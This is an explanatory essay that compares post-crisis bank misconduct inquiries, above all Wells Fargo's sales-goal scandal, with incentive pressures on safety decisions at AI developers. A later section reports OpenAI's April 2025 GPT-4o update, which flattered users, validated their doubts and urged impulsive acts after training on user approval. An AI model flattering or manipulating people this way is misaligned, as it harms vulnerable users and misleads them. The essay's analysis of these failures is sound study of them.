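# What bank misconduct inquiries reveal about incentive structures inside AI developers

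## Bank misconduct inquiries and safety decisions at AI developers

A bank misconduct inquiry investigates why a bank's staff cheated customers, broke rules or ran up losses that the bank's own controls should have stopped. Parliaments, regulators and boards of directors ran several in the years after the financial crisis of 2007–09. The events ranged from sham accounts to derivatives trades, but investigators repeatedly found the same few causes: sales targets, pay, risk staff without power, bad news that never reached the top, and senior managers who faced no personal consequences.

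AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), have a version of the same problem, because the firm that earns money from a model also judges whether it is safe enough to sell. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, urged these companies to borrow risk management practices from other industries instead of inventing their own. Whether they are also prone to the banks' troubles is a separate question, and the answer depends first on how good the evidence about banks is.

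### Six inquiries

After the LIBOR scandal, in which bank staff manipulated a benchmark interest rate, the UK Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which published *Changing banking for good* (2013). *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a staff report from the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examines the derivatives trades nicknamed the "London Whale", which cost JPMorgan Chase at least $6.2 billion in 2012. Wells Fargo's own directors produced its *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) after US authorities penalised the bank over accounts that staff had opened without customers' consent.

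Australia held two inquiries at nearly the same time. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, appointed a panel of three to examine the largest bank. The panel reported about six months later in *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018). The government gave a much wider brief to Kenneth Hayne, a retired High Court judge. He held 68 days of hearings, according to Banking Day's *Final words, Hayne retires for summer*, and presented his conclusions in the Royal Commission into Misconduct in the Banking, Superannuation and Financial Services Industry's *Final Report* (2019). The law firm Paul, Weiss wrote Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) after Archegos, the private investment firm of the trader Bill Hwang, defaulted and cost the bank about $5.5 billion.

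| Inquiry | Who commissioned it | Powers | Evidence | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards | Both Houses of the UK Parliament | Could demand documents and examine witnesses | Seven volumes of oral and written evidence | Top bankers dodged blame by pleading ignorance or collective decisions |
| Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations | The subcommittee itself, with both parties' staff | Subpoena, which did not reach former staff in London | Nearly 90,000 documents, over 200 recorded calls and chats, over 25 interviews | Traders hid losses while the bank disregarded its own risk limits |
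| Wells Fargo | The bank's independent directors | No power to compel; relied on cooperation | 100 interviews, a search across 35 million documents | Sales pressure drove staff to open accounts nobody wanted |
| Laker and colleagues | APRA | Bank produced documents voluntarily | Over 90 interviews, about 6,000 survey replies, over 10,000 documents | Financial success made the bank complacent about compliance and conduct |
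| Royal Commission into Misconduct in the Banking, Superannuation and Financial Services Industry | Australian government | Could summon witnesses and documents under the Royal Commissions Act 1902 | 134 witnesses, 10,323 public submissions on past conduct | Firms rewarded sales and profit whether or not staff obeyed the law |
| Credit Suisse | A committee of four directors | No power to compel; relied on cooperation | Over 80 interviews, over 10 million documents, in three months | Business and risk staff had the warnings and did not act |

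### What such reports can and cannot show

All six inquiries began with a disaster. None of the investigators also looked for banks with the same bonuses and the same weak risk staff where nothing went wrong, so their findings cannot show how often those conditions end in misconduct. Hayne chose his case studies as "reasonably illustrative" of the complaints he received, and argued that more examples would not have changed his conclusions. This is a reasonable way to establish what happened, but a poor basis for judging how much of it pay caused. The Royal Commission itself reported that schemes measuring sales and profit ran throughout the industry, so honest advisers worked under them too.

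The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Wells Fargo, where the directors' consultants compared misconduct allegations within the bank over about a decade. Allegations rose as sales goals got harder to meet and fell once the bank slowed the growth in goals. But at about the same time, a newspaper exposed the practices and management began policing them more strictly, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from the change in goals.

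These reports are good at reconstructing the sequence of events. Investigators can use emails, committee minutes and, at JPMorgan, taped phone calls to establish who knew what and when, which lets them rule out some explanations. The Paul, Weiss lawyers could rule out the theory that Credit Suisse lacked information, because its systems had repeatedly flagged Archegos. But the record has gaps where key people declined to talk. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Wells Fargo division at the centre of the scandal, refused an interview on her lawyers' advice. Several former JPMorgan employees in London also refused to speak to the Senate, whose investigators had to rely on bank representatives reading aloud parts of the notes from the bank's own interviews.

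Another issue is who pays for the inquiry. Stephen Sanger, chairman of the Wells Fargo board, also chaired the four-director committee that ran the investigation. The board had also asked the committee to advise on shareholders' demands for litigation over the scandal. The directors put most of the blame on Tolstedt and the former chief executive, John Stumpf. They conceded that they should have centralised the bank's risk staff sooner, insisted on more concrete plans from management and pushed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt.

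Many readers found this lenient. Staff of the California State Assembly Banking and Finance Committee (2017) wrote that the report appeared to absolve the board. They also noted that it had no recommendations, no discussion of the chief executive before Stumpf, and very little on whether the bank had punished employees who complained. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, pointed out that, according to the investigation itself, the board's audit committee had received quarterly reports touching on sales misconduct since at least 2002. Ten months after publication, the Federal Reserve (2018), the US central bank and a supervisor of large banks, told every sitting director that the board had not met its expectations. In a separate letter to Sanger, it called his time as lead independent director "an example of ineffective oversight", as quoted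 in the Los Angeles Times' *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses* (2018). Republican staff of the House Committee on Financial Services later concluded that the board had continued to fail to hold management accountable between 2016 and 2019, when the bank was supposed to be repairing the damage.

The Wells Fargo report is weak evidence about directors but much better evidence about the sales system, because its findings on sales went against the interests of the people who commissioned it. The board cut or took back more than $180 million of senior leaders' pay as a result of those findings.

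The Credit Suisse report drew similar but milder criticism. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an opinion piece on Risk.net, noted that the Paul, Weiss lawyers did not discuss a US rule requiring a swap dealer's board or chief executive to review quarterly risk reports, or mention the committee that should have passed risk information up to the executive board. It added that three consulting firms paid a combined $50 million between 2013 and 2015 to settle claims that they had watered down reports for banks, but found no sign that Paul, Weiss had done so. In their own 2023 reports, British and American regulators criticized the division as sharply as the law firm had, which is decent corroboration of its central finding.

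Public investigators have interests too. Senator Carl Levin chaired the subcommittee that investigated JPMorgan, and one of its recommendations was that regulators implement the Merkley-Levin provisions, which curb speculative trading by banks and bear his name. APRA supplied staff to the Commonwealth Bank inquiry and set terms of reference that covered the bank's failings but not APRA's supervision of it. John Laker, one of the three panellists, had chaired APRA until 2014. These interests don't make the findings wrong, but they do suggest reading each report most sceptically where it concerns the people who commissioned it.

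### One model from training to release

At an AI developer, the subject to examine is usually the safety decision rather than misconduct in the banking sense. A safety decision is a choice to train, test, use internally, release, restrict or pause a model, or to disclose an incident, in which safety competes with speed or revenue. The example here is a hypothetical new model at a large developer. Real companies overlap these stages and differ on who makes the final decision, but they face the same choices.

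1. Training. The company spends weeks or months of computation on a huge number of specialised chips while the model learns patterns from data. Before that, somebody decides how large the run will be, how well to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and whether to stop part-way for tests. Research leaders, the chief executive and whoever allocates computing power take part, and the board may come in because of the cost. They decide partly blind. Schuett notes that larger training runs improve overall performance predictably, while particular dangerous abilities can turn up without warning.

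2. Testing. Engineers train the model further so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Safety staff, and sometimes outsiders, try to find out whether it can do dangerous things such as exploiting software flaws or helping someone build a biological weapon. METR, a research organisation, has evaluated models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. The decisions here are what to test, for how long, and how much access to give outsiders. A hurried test can miss an ability that a patient user will find later, and every extra week of testing pushes back the launch.

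3. Internal use. The company's own researchers and engineers may start working with the model well before customers do. The managers who approve this are often the ones whose teams gain from a better tool. There is no launch event to force a review, so it is easy to make this decision without noticing that it is one.

4. Release. Product and sales staff want a date, safety staff report what they found, and senior executives choose, sometimes under a board's oversight. They can release the model to everyone, limit it to selected customers, switch off certain functions or hold it back. Business partners who have built plans around the model may lean on the date too.

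5. After release. Staff watch for misuse and for faults that testing missed. Executives, with lawyers and communications people in the room, decide whether to restrict the model, withdraw it, and tell the authorities or the public what went wrong. How much they can still do depends on step 4: a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the weights, it cannot call the copies back.

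### Safety frameworks and the three lines model

Developers have tried to settle some of these choices in advance by publishing safety frameworks, which state which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A framework names dangers, sets a capability threshold for each, and describes tests that would show a model getting close to it. If a model crosses a threshold, the company has committed to put stronger safeguards in place before going further. For example, the threshold might be that the model gives real help to a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon, and the safeguards might be filters on such conversations and tighter security around the model's weights. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise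 to publish a framework.

An AI developer's safety threshold resembles a bank's risk limit. At Credit Suisse, credit officers capped how much the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, and the trading side had to stay under the cap. In both cases, people set a limit while they are calm to bind themselves when a client or a launch date is pressing. One big difference is that the developer writes the threshold, designs the test, interprets the result and can amend the policy afterwards. A bank also sets many of its own limits, but a supervisor can inspect the bank and ask about breaches.

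Financial firms usually divide responsibility for risk under the three lines model, which most listed companies have adopted, according to Schuett. The first line is the business itself, which sells the products and is responsible for the risks. The second is the risk function, whose staff monitor and challenge those risks without earning revenue. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board of directors so that senior managers cannot edit its findings.

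At Credit Suisse, the first line included a small risk unit within the business that lent to hedge funds. This unit set how much collateral each client had to post, while a separate credit risk department, the second line, rated the clients and set the limits. The Paul, Weiss lawyers said that the controls existed and had identified the danger. But a three-line structure does not guarantee that the second line will prevail when it disagrees with the first.

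The three lines of defence model fits an AI developer awkwardly. Research and product teams are clearly the first line. Safety staff are harder to place, since the same people may build a model's safeguards, test them, and then advise on whether the model is fit to release, which is a bit like a bank asking its traders' own risk unit to do the credit department's job. Schuett, in an early assessment made from outside the companies, judged that developers did not seem to follow best practice in risk governance and should create an internal audit function. He also acknowledges that audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. Wells Fargo's auditors, for example, reviewed the controls relevant to the bank's misconduct and largely found them effective.

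### Carrying a finding from a bank to a developer

Applying a mechanism from the bank inquiries to AI developers requires establishing what the bank evidence shows, how strong it is, and whether the same conditions exist at AI developers. Sales targets produced fake accounts at Wells Fargo because staff had numbers to hit, managers punished those who missed them, and staff could fake the results. A developer with ambitious targets but no way to fake results might only exhaust its engineers, or it might have a different failure, such as less thorough testing, which nobody would call fraud.

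The next step is to work out what you would expect to observe if the mechanism were at work, and what you would expect if it were not. For example, if the suspicion is that launch dates leave too little time for testing, it would gain support if test periods shrank whenever a rival announced a product. It would lose support if launches slipped because the safety staff asked for more time, and those staff kept their influence afterwards. An observation that fits both possibilities provides very little evidence, and much of what people say about AI developers is of this kind.

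Reckless decisions are harder to detect at AI developers than misconduct was at banks, for two reasons. First, bank customers noticed missing money and complained, more than 10,000 of them to the Royal Commission alone, whereas a reckless decision about a model may do no visible harm for years, or ever. Second, most public evidence about developers concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, with much less on Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Having less evidence about a developer does not mean it has fewer problems. Commonwealth Bank had industry-leading customer satisfaction scores during the years when, as Laker and colleagues found, it was failing to hear its customers' complaints.

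## Sales targets and pressure at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's branches sold ordinary products such as checking accounts, savings accounts, debit cards and online bill payment. Executives wanted each household to hold as many of these as possible, a strategy bankers call cross-selling. By 2002 they were promoting a goal of eight products per customer, with the slogan "Eight is Great". They also published the average number of products per household, which was 6.16 at the end of 2013, and cited its steady rise to investors as proof that the strategy worked.

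US officials later examined much of what the bank's directors had investigated. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, signed in February 2020, includes a statement of facts that the bank accepted as true. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, had filed its *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* a month earlier. The notice is weaker evidence because it contains accusations against five former executives, but it quotes sworn testimony and internal emails and fills some gaps in the directors' account.

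### How the goals reached the branch

Tolstedt, who ran the branch division, and Matthew Raphaelson, her head of planning and finance, set the sales goals each year. People in the division called them "50/50 plans" because leaders expected only half of the regions to meet them. When one executive proposed a plan with 4% growth in 2002, Tolstedt told him that the minimum was 10%, according to the OCC. Many companies set goals that half the organisation will miss, and whether this is a problem depends on how they treat the half that misses.

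Each year's goal also started from the previous year's sales, including accounts that nobody wanted. Suppose a branch opens 1,000 accounts in a year and customers want only 900 of them. If the goal rises by 10% a year and demand stays flat, staff must open 1,100 accounts the next year, 200 of them unwanted, and 1,210 the year after, 310 of them unwanted. Regional managers complained about this, and the bank admitted to the Department of Justice that the division's leaders rarely accounted for misconduct in the previous year's figures when they set the next goals.

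The division pushed the goals down through regions and districts to branches and individual bankers, the branch staff who open accounts. A scorecard, updated daily, showed managers each person's progress against the plan. A report called the Motivator ranked regions and districts, and witnesses told the directors' lawyers that some managers "lived and died by" it. Shelley Freeman, then the regional president in Los Angeles, emailed her staff in 2007 that she hated numbers starting with 9, meaning anything short of 100% of goal. Five years later she wrote that she was sorry and that, in her experience, rankings encouraged more bad behaviour than good.

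Every January from 2003, the division ran a campaign called Jump into January, with higher daily targets. Managers encouraged bankers to list friends and relatives as prospects, and bankers often held back accounts in December to count them in January. In Los Angeles, managers ran past a line of colleagues in themed costumes to a whiteboard, where they reported their sales. According to the OCC, the monthly goal during the campaign was as high as 12% of the year's total, compared with about 8% if sales goals were spread evenly. Regional leaders told Tolstedt's team that the campaign produced poor accounts, but one witness said that Tolstedt was "scared to death" of what ending it would do to the year's sales.

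The pressure also spread by imitation. Pam Conboy took Arizona from last place to first in the regional rankings within two years. Witnesses attributed this partly to good management and partly to intense pressure, including several calls a day about sales and "rally" days that extended the January campaign into February and March. One manager under her complained that district managers were teaching branches to invent needs so they could sell customers several accounts on the same day. Tolstedt had Conboy present her methods at a leadership conference, and other regions sent their leaders to study them.

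### Dismissal, promotion and a few dollars a sale

The division regularly promoted the people who sold most, at all levels. Bankers who sold well became managers while still inexperienced, having learned that sales were what mattered. From 2010 the division also tied performance ratings to sales goals, so someone who fell short could lose their bonus and get a bad review.

Employees could also lose their jobs for missing sales goals. The directors' lawyers did not establish how often this happened, but the OCC counted about 8,520 people dismissed for poor sales performance between 2011 and the third quarter of 2016. Over nearly the same period, the bank dismissed about 5,300 for sales misconduct. The bank's head of corporate investigations testified that an employee who missed her goals was almost certain to be noticed by her boss, while one who opened an unauthorised account had very little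 chance of being caught. If these figures are right, an honest banker with an impossible goal was in more danger of being fired than one who cheated. In a 2009 email, an investigations manager described a banker whose manager was preparing to fire him even though he had reached 105% of his goal.

The bonus was small compared with losing a job. In the first quarter of 2012, a banker could earn $250 for averaging about 9 qualifying sales a day, $500 for about 11, and $800 for 13. A quarter has about 63 working days, so moving up a tier took about 126 extra sales.

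| Sales per day | Sales per quarter | Quarterly payout | Pay per extra sale, compared with the tier below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 567 | $250 | n/a |
| 11 | 693 | $500 | $1.98 |
| 13 | 819 | $800 | $2.38 |

Thirteen sales a day is one every 37 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and the extra sales paid about $2 each. The table leaves out the money bankers could also earn for daily profit and customer satisfaction. It also doesn't show that the payout came in steps, so a banker a few sales short of a tier in the last week of the quarter could earn $250 or $300 by making them. That is enough to tempt some people, but it is hard to believe that it explains misconduct on this scale.

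The directors' lawyers read 1,341 records of investigations that had ended in dismissal or resignation, mostly of branch staff. Most of the people dismissed had admitted misconduct, and they frequently blamed sales pressure but rarely mentioned bonuses. *Lessons Learned from the Wells Fargo Sales Practices Investigation Report*, by the law partners Karp and Gonzalez, points out that public discussion had centred on incentive pay, while the investigation identified pressure and goals as the main motive.

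The records were not a random sample, and the lawyers deliberately picked a disproportionate number of managers. Pressure from a boss is also a more flattering excuse than greed, as the directors acknowledged. One senior executive who read 19 complaints from the bank's ethics hotline in September 2016 thought at least half of them involved both pressure and greed. The motives are also hard to separate because each fake sale raised a banker's score, ranking and bonus at once.

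Still, the bank's own staff had reached the same conclusion before there was a scandal to excuse. In 2012 an internal project team told Tolstedt's leadership that some managers were rating employees on sales alone, and that employees were making bad sales because they feared for their jobs. The team also recommended that the division stop raising its goals. Pay probably mattered more at the top, since the bank admitted to the Department of Justice that growth in products per household affected some executives' pay, apparently including Tolstedt's. So a company that pays its junior staff no commission could have the same problem if missing a target hurts them enough in other ways.

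### What happened when the goals eased

Wells Fargo logged 288 allegations of sales misconduct in the second quarter of 2007 and 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. Some of the increase came from the staff it gained by acquiring Wachovia, another large bank, during those years, but allegations per employee still nearly tripled. Dismissals and resignations that followed investigations went from 61 a quarter to 447, a fourfold rise per employee.

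The funding rate is the share of new checking and savings accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum. It fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, while the division raised its goals every year. Leaders then trimmed the goals for 2013 and again for 2014, though staff still could not reach them. The funding rate began to rise in 2013 and passed 95% by 2016. Allegations had fallen to 958 a quarter by early 2016.

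The allegation counts are especially hard to interpret because they measure what people reported, not what staff did, and scrutiny rose over the same period. According to the OCC, the bank did not search its own data for suspicious patterns until about 2012. Allegations peaked in late 2013, which coincided with a sweep of Los Angeles branches and the first newspaper stories. The division then paused the searches from December 2013 until about July 2014, partly because executives worried about how many people it was firing. Allegations may have fallen later partly because the bank was looking less hard, and partly because staff who had seen colleagues fired stopped cheating.

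The funding rate is better evidence because it doesn't depend on reports. But by the end of 2013 the division had written the rate into branch bankers' bonus plans, which gave bankers a new reason to get accounts funded regardless of any change in the goals.

Comparing months within the same year best isolates the effect of the sales targets. In every year from 2008, the funding rate in January was below that year's monthly average. The targets changed in January, while the staff and the level of scrutiny can't have changed much from the months around it. January customers might differ from others in some way, but the accounts that bankers held over from December presumably belonged to real customers, which should have raised the January rate.

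The locations also fit a link between sales pressure and misconduct, though less clearly. The directors described the heaviest pressure in Los Angeles and Arizona, where the consultants also found the most suspected fake funding. But witnesses described the managers there after the scandal broke, when they already knew where the trouble had been.

### A quality check that staff could fake

The division's executives knew that sales goals could produce worthless accounts, and they relied on the funding rate to detect them. Starting in 2010, district managers risked losing part of their bonus if the rate fell below 85%. This rule would have exposed a branch that opened thousands of empty accounts.

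But the minimum share of funded accounts worked as an allowance for empty ones. Even after the standard rose to 87.5%, one new account in eight could stay empty. Conboy told one district manager to coach branches to stay above 87.5% and reminded him that they had discussed the "opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts", which implied that a branch with no empty accounts was not selling hard enough.

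Other staff used what the bank called simulated funding. A banker opened an extra account for a customer, often without asking. The banker then moved just enough from the customer's existing account to count as a first deposit ($100 in one case investigators recorded), collected the sales credit, and in many cases moved the money back. Some bankers used their own money instead. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers later identified about 1.5 million accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015, that might fit this description. The figure is an upper estimate, because customers can also move money in and out of new accounts for innocent reasons.

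Some employees manipulated customer surveys by entering false phone numbers or their own email addresses, so that the bank could not contact customers who might complain. The Los Angeles Times' *Times investigation of Wells Fargo culture provokes strong reaction* (2013) also described this practice. One branch manager and her staff removed at least 192 customers' phone numbers. The bank admitted to the Department of Justice that millions of customer accounts carried a Wells Fargo email address, a generic wrong phone number, or the address of a branch or an employee's home. Meanwhile, the good survey results reassured executives.

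The funding rate also didn't reveal the problem in Los Angeles. After 2009 the region's rate was consistently better than the rate for the whole division, even after the consultants removed the suspected fakes. An executive who watched only that number would have worried about other regions while Los Angeles was becoming the centre of simulated funding.

Some executives didn't want a stricter check. They used the word "slippage" for products that customers cancelled, never used or never needed, and regarded some of it as a normal part of retail. Many witnesses said Raphaelson encouraged regional leaders to accept ten poor accounts to get one good one. In August 2012 a member of his team warned, probably correctly, that if enforcement became too burdensome, staff would attempt fewer sales and miss good ones. The executives weighed lost sales against accounts that seemed to cost customers nothing,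 and for years they did not ask whether customers had agreed to those accounts.

### Why a 1% dismissal rate looked like good news

In November 2013, after the first newspaper story, Stumpf, the chief executive, asked how many people the division was dismissing for sales misconduct and was told roughly 1,000 a year, or 1% of its workforce. Stumpf was pleased, because he took this to mean that 99% of employees were doing their jobs properly. Raphaelson's reaction to similar figures was "mind boggling to me it's so low." He guessed that the bank's staff were more ethical than the general population, but added that he had no data to support this.

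This was a bad mistake, though an easy one to make. The 1% counted only the employees the bank caught, so it depended as much on the bank's detection as on its employees' honesty. It was also a yearly rate, and the division lost and replaced between 30% and 41% of its staff each year. Each year's 1% therefore came from a partly new group, so the share who cheated at some point had to be higher. The trend, or a comparison with other banks, would have been more useful.

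The OCC described how few cases of suspected misconduct the bank investigated. In 2013 its monitoring team investigated a banker for simulated funding only after about 50 suspicious accounts in five months, or if suspicious accounts made up more than 10% of those the banker opened over four months. When monitoring resumed in 2014, about 30,000 employees a month showed some sign of simulated funding, and the team referred only the most extreme 0.01%, about three people, for investigation. In 2015 it loosened the threshold slightly and referred 15 to 18 a month. Many of the 30,000 may have done nothing wrong. But if 1,000 dismissals a year is about 1% of staff, 30,000 is close to a third, and three referrals a month couldn't show that the rest were honest.

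Stumpf was still using the 1% figure in May 2015, when Los Angeles sued the bank. He wrote to a colleague that the problem was "not systemic". He said that only about 1% of staff had lost their jobs for gaming the system, and that two-thirds of those had merely gamed the monitoring, for example by changing phone numbers. That should have alarmed him, because people who change phone numbers to avoid a survey usually have something to hide from the customer. He later agreed under oath that the problem had been systemic.

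Nobody knows how many employees cheated. The bank admitted to the Department of Justice that it had referred more than 23,000 for investigation between 2011 and 2016. In its charges, the OCC estimated that hundreds of thousands had cheated over 14 years, partly by extrapolating from the bank's monitoring thresholds. In its final decisions on three of the executives, after a 38-day hearing, the OCC (2025) said that thousands of employees had committed misconduct under pressure to meet unreasonable goals. The figure of thousands is well supported, but the estimate of hundreds of thousands depends on how many of the warning signs from monitoring reflected real misconduct.

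### The people who objected

By August 2004, a manager in Wells Fargo's internal investigations group had identified the cause of the sales misconduct. He counted 63 cases of staff gaming their sales figures in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004, with dismissals rising from 21 to 223. He concluded that employees felt they could not meet their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. He noted that two other banks had cut such dismissals sharply by changing their incentive schemes, and recommended that Wells Fargo consider lowering or abolishing its sales goals and stop threatening to fire people who missed them.

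The internal report was a thorough warning. It identified a trend and its cause, drew a comparison and proposed a remedy, twelve years before the bank abolished the sales goals. It went to the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and personnel staff, among others. The directors' lawyers found no sign that it went any higher, and a memo that Tolstedt received that December left out its contents. Other investigators used stronger language. One wrote in 2004 that he wanted a senior executive to be constantly aware of "this growing plague", and another in 2005 described the problem as "spiraling out of control".

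Tolstedt and Raphaelson both understood the danger in principle. In 2004 Tolstedt wrote to Stumpf that a bank which pays its bankers only on sales per day, while offering products that encourage bad selling, is "asking for trouble". In October 2012 Raphaelson told the bank's chief risk officer that he kept in mind the investor Charlie Munger's saying: "Low goals do cause lower performance and high goals increase the percentage of cheating."

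By then the objections were coming from senior managers inside the division. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, and her regional team were among the most outspoken. In 2012 they argued that the goals were too high and were producing bad accounts and unethical sales. They particularly wanted the bank to stop rewarding second checking accounts for customers who already had one. Tolstedt's circle saw this as the usual haggling over targets by regional managers and as an excuse for poor management on the West Coast. That suspicion was reasonable in any single year, but it became much less so as nearly all the senior regional leaders came to raise the same objections.

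Investors' expectations made it hard to back down from the sales targets. In October 2012 the division's risk officer asked a colleague why Tolstedt was drawing up a plan that they knew nobody could meet. The colleague replied that she was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric". The fake accounts did little to raise that metric. When the directors' consultants removed every unfunded account, every suspected case of simulated funding and every potentially unauthorised credit card, it never fell by more than 0.04 in any quarter. Unused products mattered more, since debit cards could stay in the count for up to four years without being used. Executives privately estimated that as many as 10% of the counted products had gone unused for a year.

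In 2015 a regional leader was still urging colleagues to fight every year against including second checking accounts in the bonus plan, "especially since I think one day we will be asked why". Tolstedt agreed in 2016 to try leaving those accounts out of the plan, but the bank abolished its sales goals that autumn, before the test had begun.

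## Usage targets, launch dates and competition at AI developers

Most people who make safety decisions at an AI developer have no daily quota like the one Wells Fargo set its bankers. Another measure could have the same effect if managers judge staff by it and staff can satisfy it at the expense of safety. The obvious candidates are product usage figures, launch dates, and the capability thresholds in safety frameworks. The evidence is strongest for usage figures, because OpenAI published an account of a bad release that those figures helped to cause.

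### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It told a user who had jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update.

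OpenAI changes ChatGPT's behavior by training an existing model further. Engineers have the model write responses to a prompt, score them, and adjust the model to produce more responses like those that scored well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, engineers added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of a chatbot that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked good on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

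Before one release, OpenAI ran standard test questions, safety tests, and hands-on sessions in which experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their ratings and habits. The results on the test questions generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model. A week later, it described this decision as "the wrong call".

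By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. The company admitted in its first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

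*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The update, known internally as HH, was one of many candidates. According to four employees, people in the user test preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. The update was overseen by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, whose team by then treated the rate at which people returned as an important measure.

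The two accounts disagree about how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. If OpenAI is right, executives overrode a vague feeling, which is easy to do when every metric looks good, whereas if the employees are right, executives overrode experts who had identified the problem. Some of the employees spoke anonymously and the company has a reputation to protect, so it is hard to choose between them. Both accounts agree on the main point, that good user results outweighed the testers' doubts, and OpenAI had no reason to invent that.

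At Wells Fargo, bankers learned to fake the funding rate, which was meant to check account quality. The OpenAI episode was similar, except that nobody needed to fake anything. Engineers trained the model partly on users' approval and then relied on users' approval to decide whether the training had worked. Flattery raises approval in both cases, so an A/B test on more people would have made the engineers more confident in the same wrong answer.

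OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. Some experts were astounded that it had no such test already, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The March version that OpenAI restored was also flawed. It was one of the recent updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed for making ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". The company kept it because going back to an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

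How much harm followed is uncertain. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases, and the count doesn't show how many people would have had a crisis anyway. OpenAI was in a poor position to know because its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Wells Fargo's executives similarly took comfort in a low count of misconduct that reflected how little the bank had searched for it.

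### A goal of 5% more daily users

When OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, Turley recalled, colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used the product. OpenAI now defends tracking how often people return by saying that they come back to a product that is useful to them. Hannah Wong, its spokesperson, said the aim was to help users "thrive and reach their goals". This is reasonable for most software, but less clearly so for a chatbot that can act as a friend. In a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use is harmful, but it does mean that a rise in daily use isn't necessarily good.

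In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. The charity Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that it was cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, writing that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

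The 5% usage goal is the closest thing to a Wells Fargo sales goal in the public evidence on AI developers, but it applied to a whole product, and the reporting doesn't show that individual employees lost pay or jobs over it, or that anyone weakened a safeguard to reach it. It also doesn't seem unreasonable compared with Wells Fargo's "50/50 plans", which executives expected half of the bank's regions to miss. OpenAI had recently released a model that some users liked less, partly because it was safer, which suggests that usage didn't dictate every decision. But the memo came two months after that release, and in the same month Altman announced that ChatGPT could be a friend again because, he said, the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues.

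Whether the 5% goal did harm depends on what happened to proposals that raised use but worried the safety staff. If those staff could still stop them while the company was behind target, the goal was harmless. OpenAI has not published that information, and even less is public about engagement goals at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, which gives them a motive to keep people on a chatbot for longer, but that is an inference from their business, not evidence of what their managers ask for.

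### Days and months of testing

A launch date can also create the same kind of pressure as a sales target, because the easiest way to meet it may be to test less. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models, compared with several months before. GPT-4, released in 2023, had been evaluated for six months, while some testers of the forthcoming o3 had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. Employees had earlier told The Washington Post that OpenAI squeezed testing of the original GPT-4o into one week to meet a May 2024 launch date.

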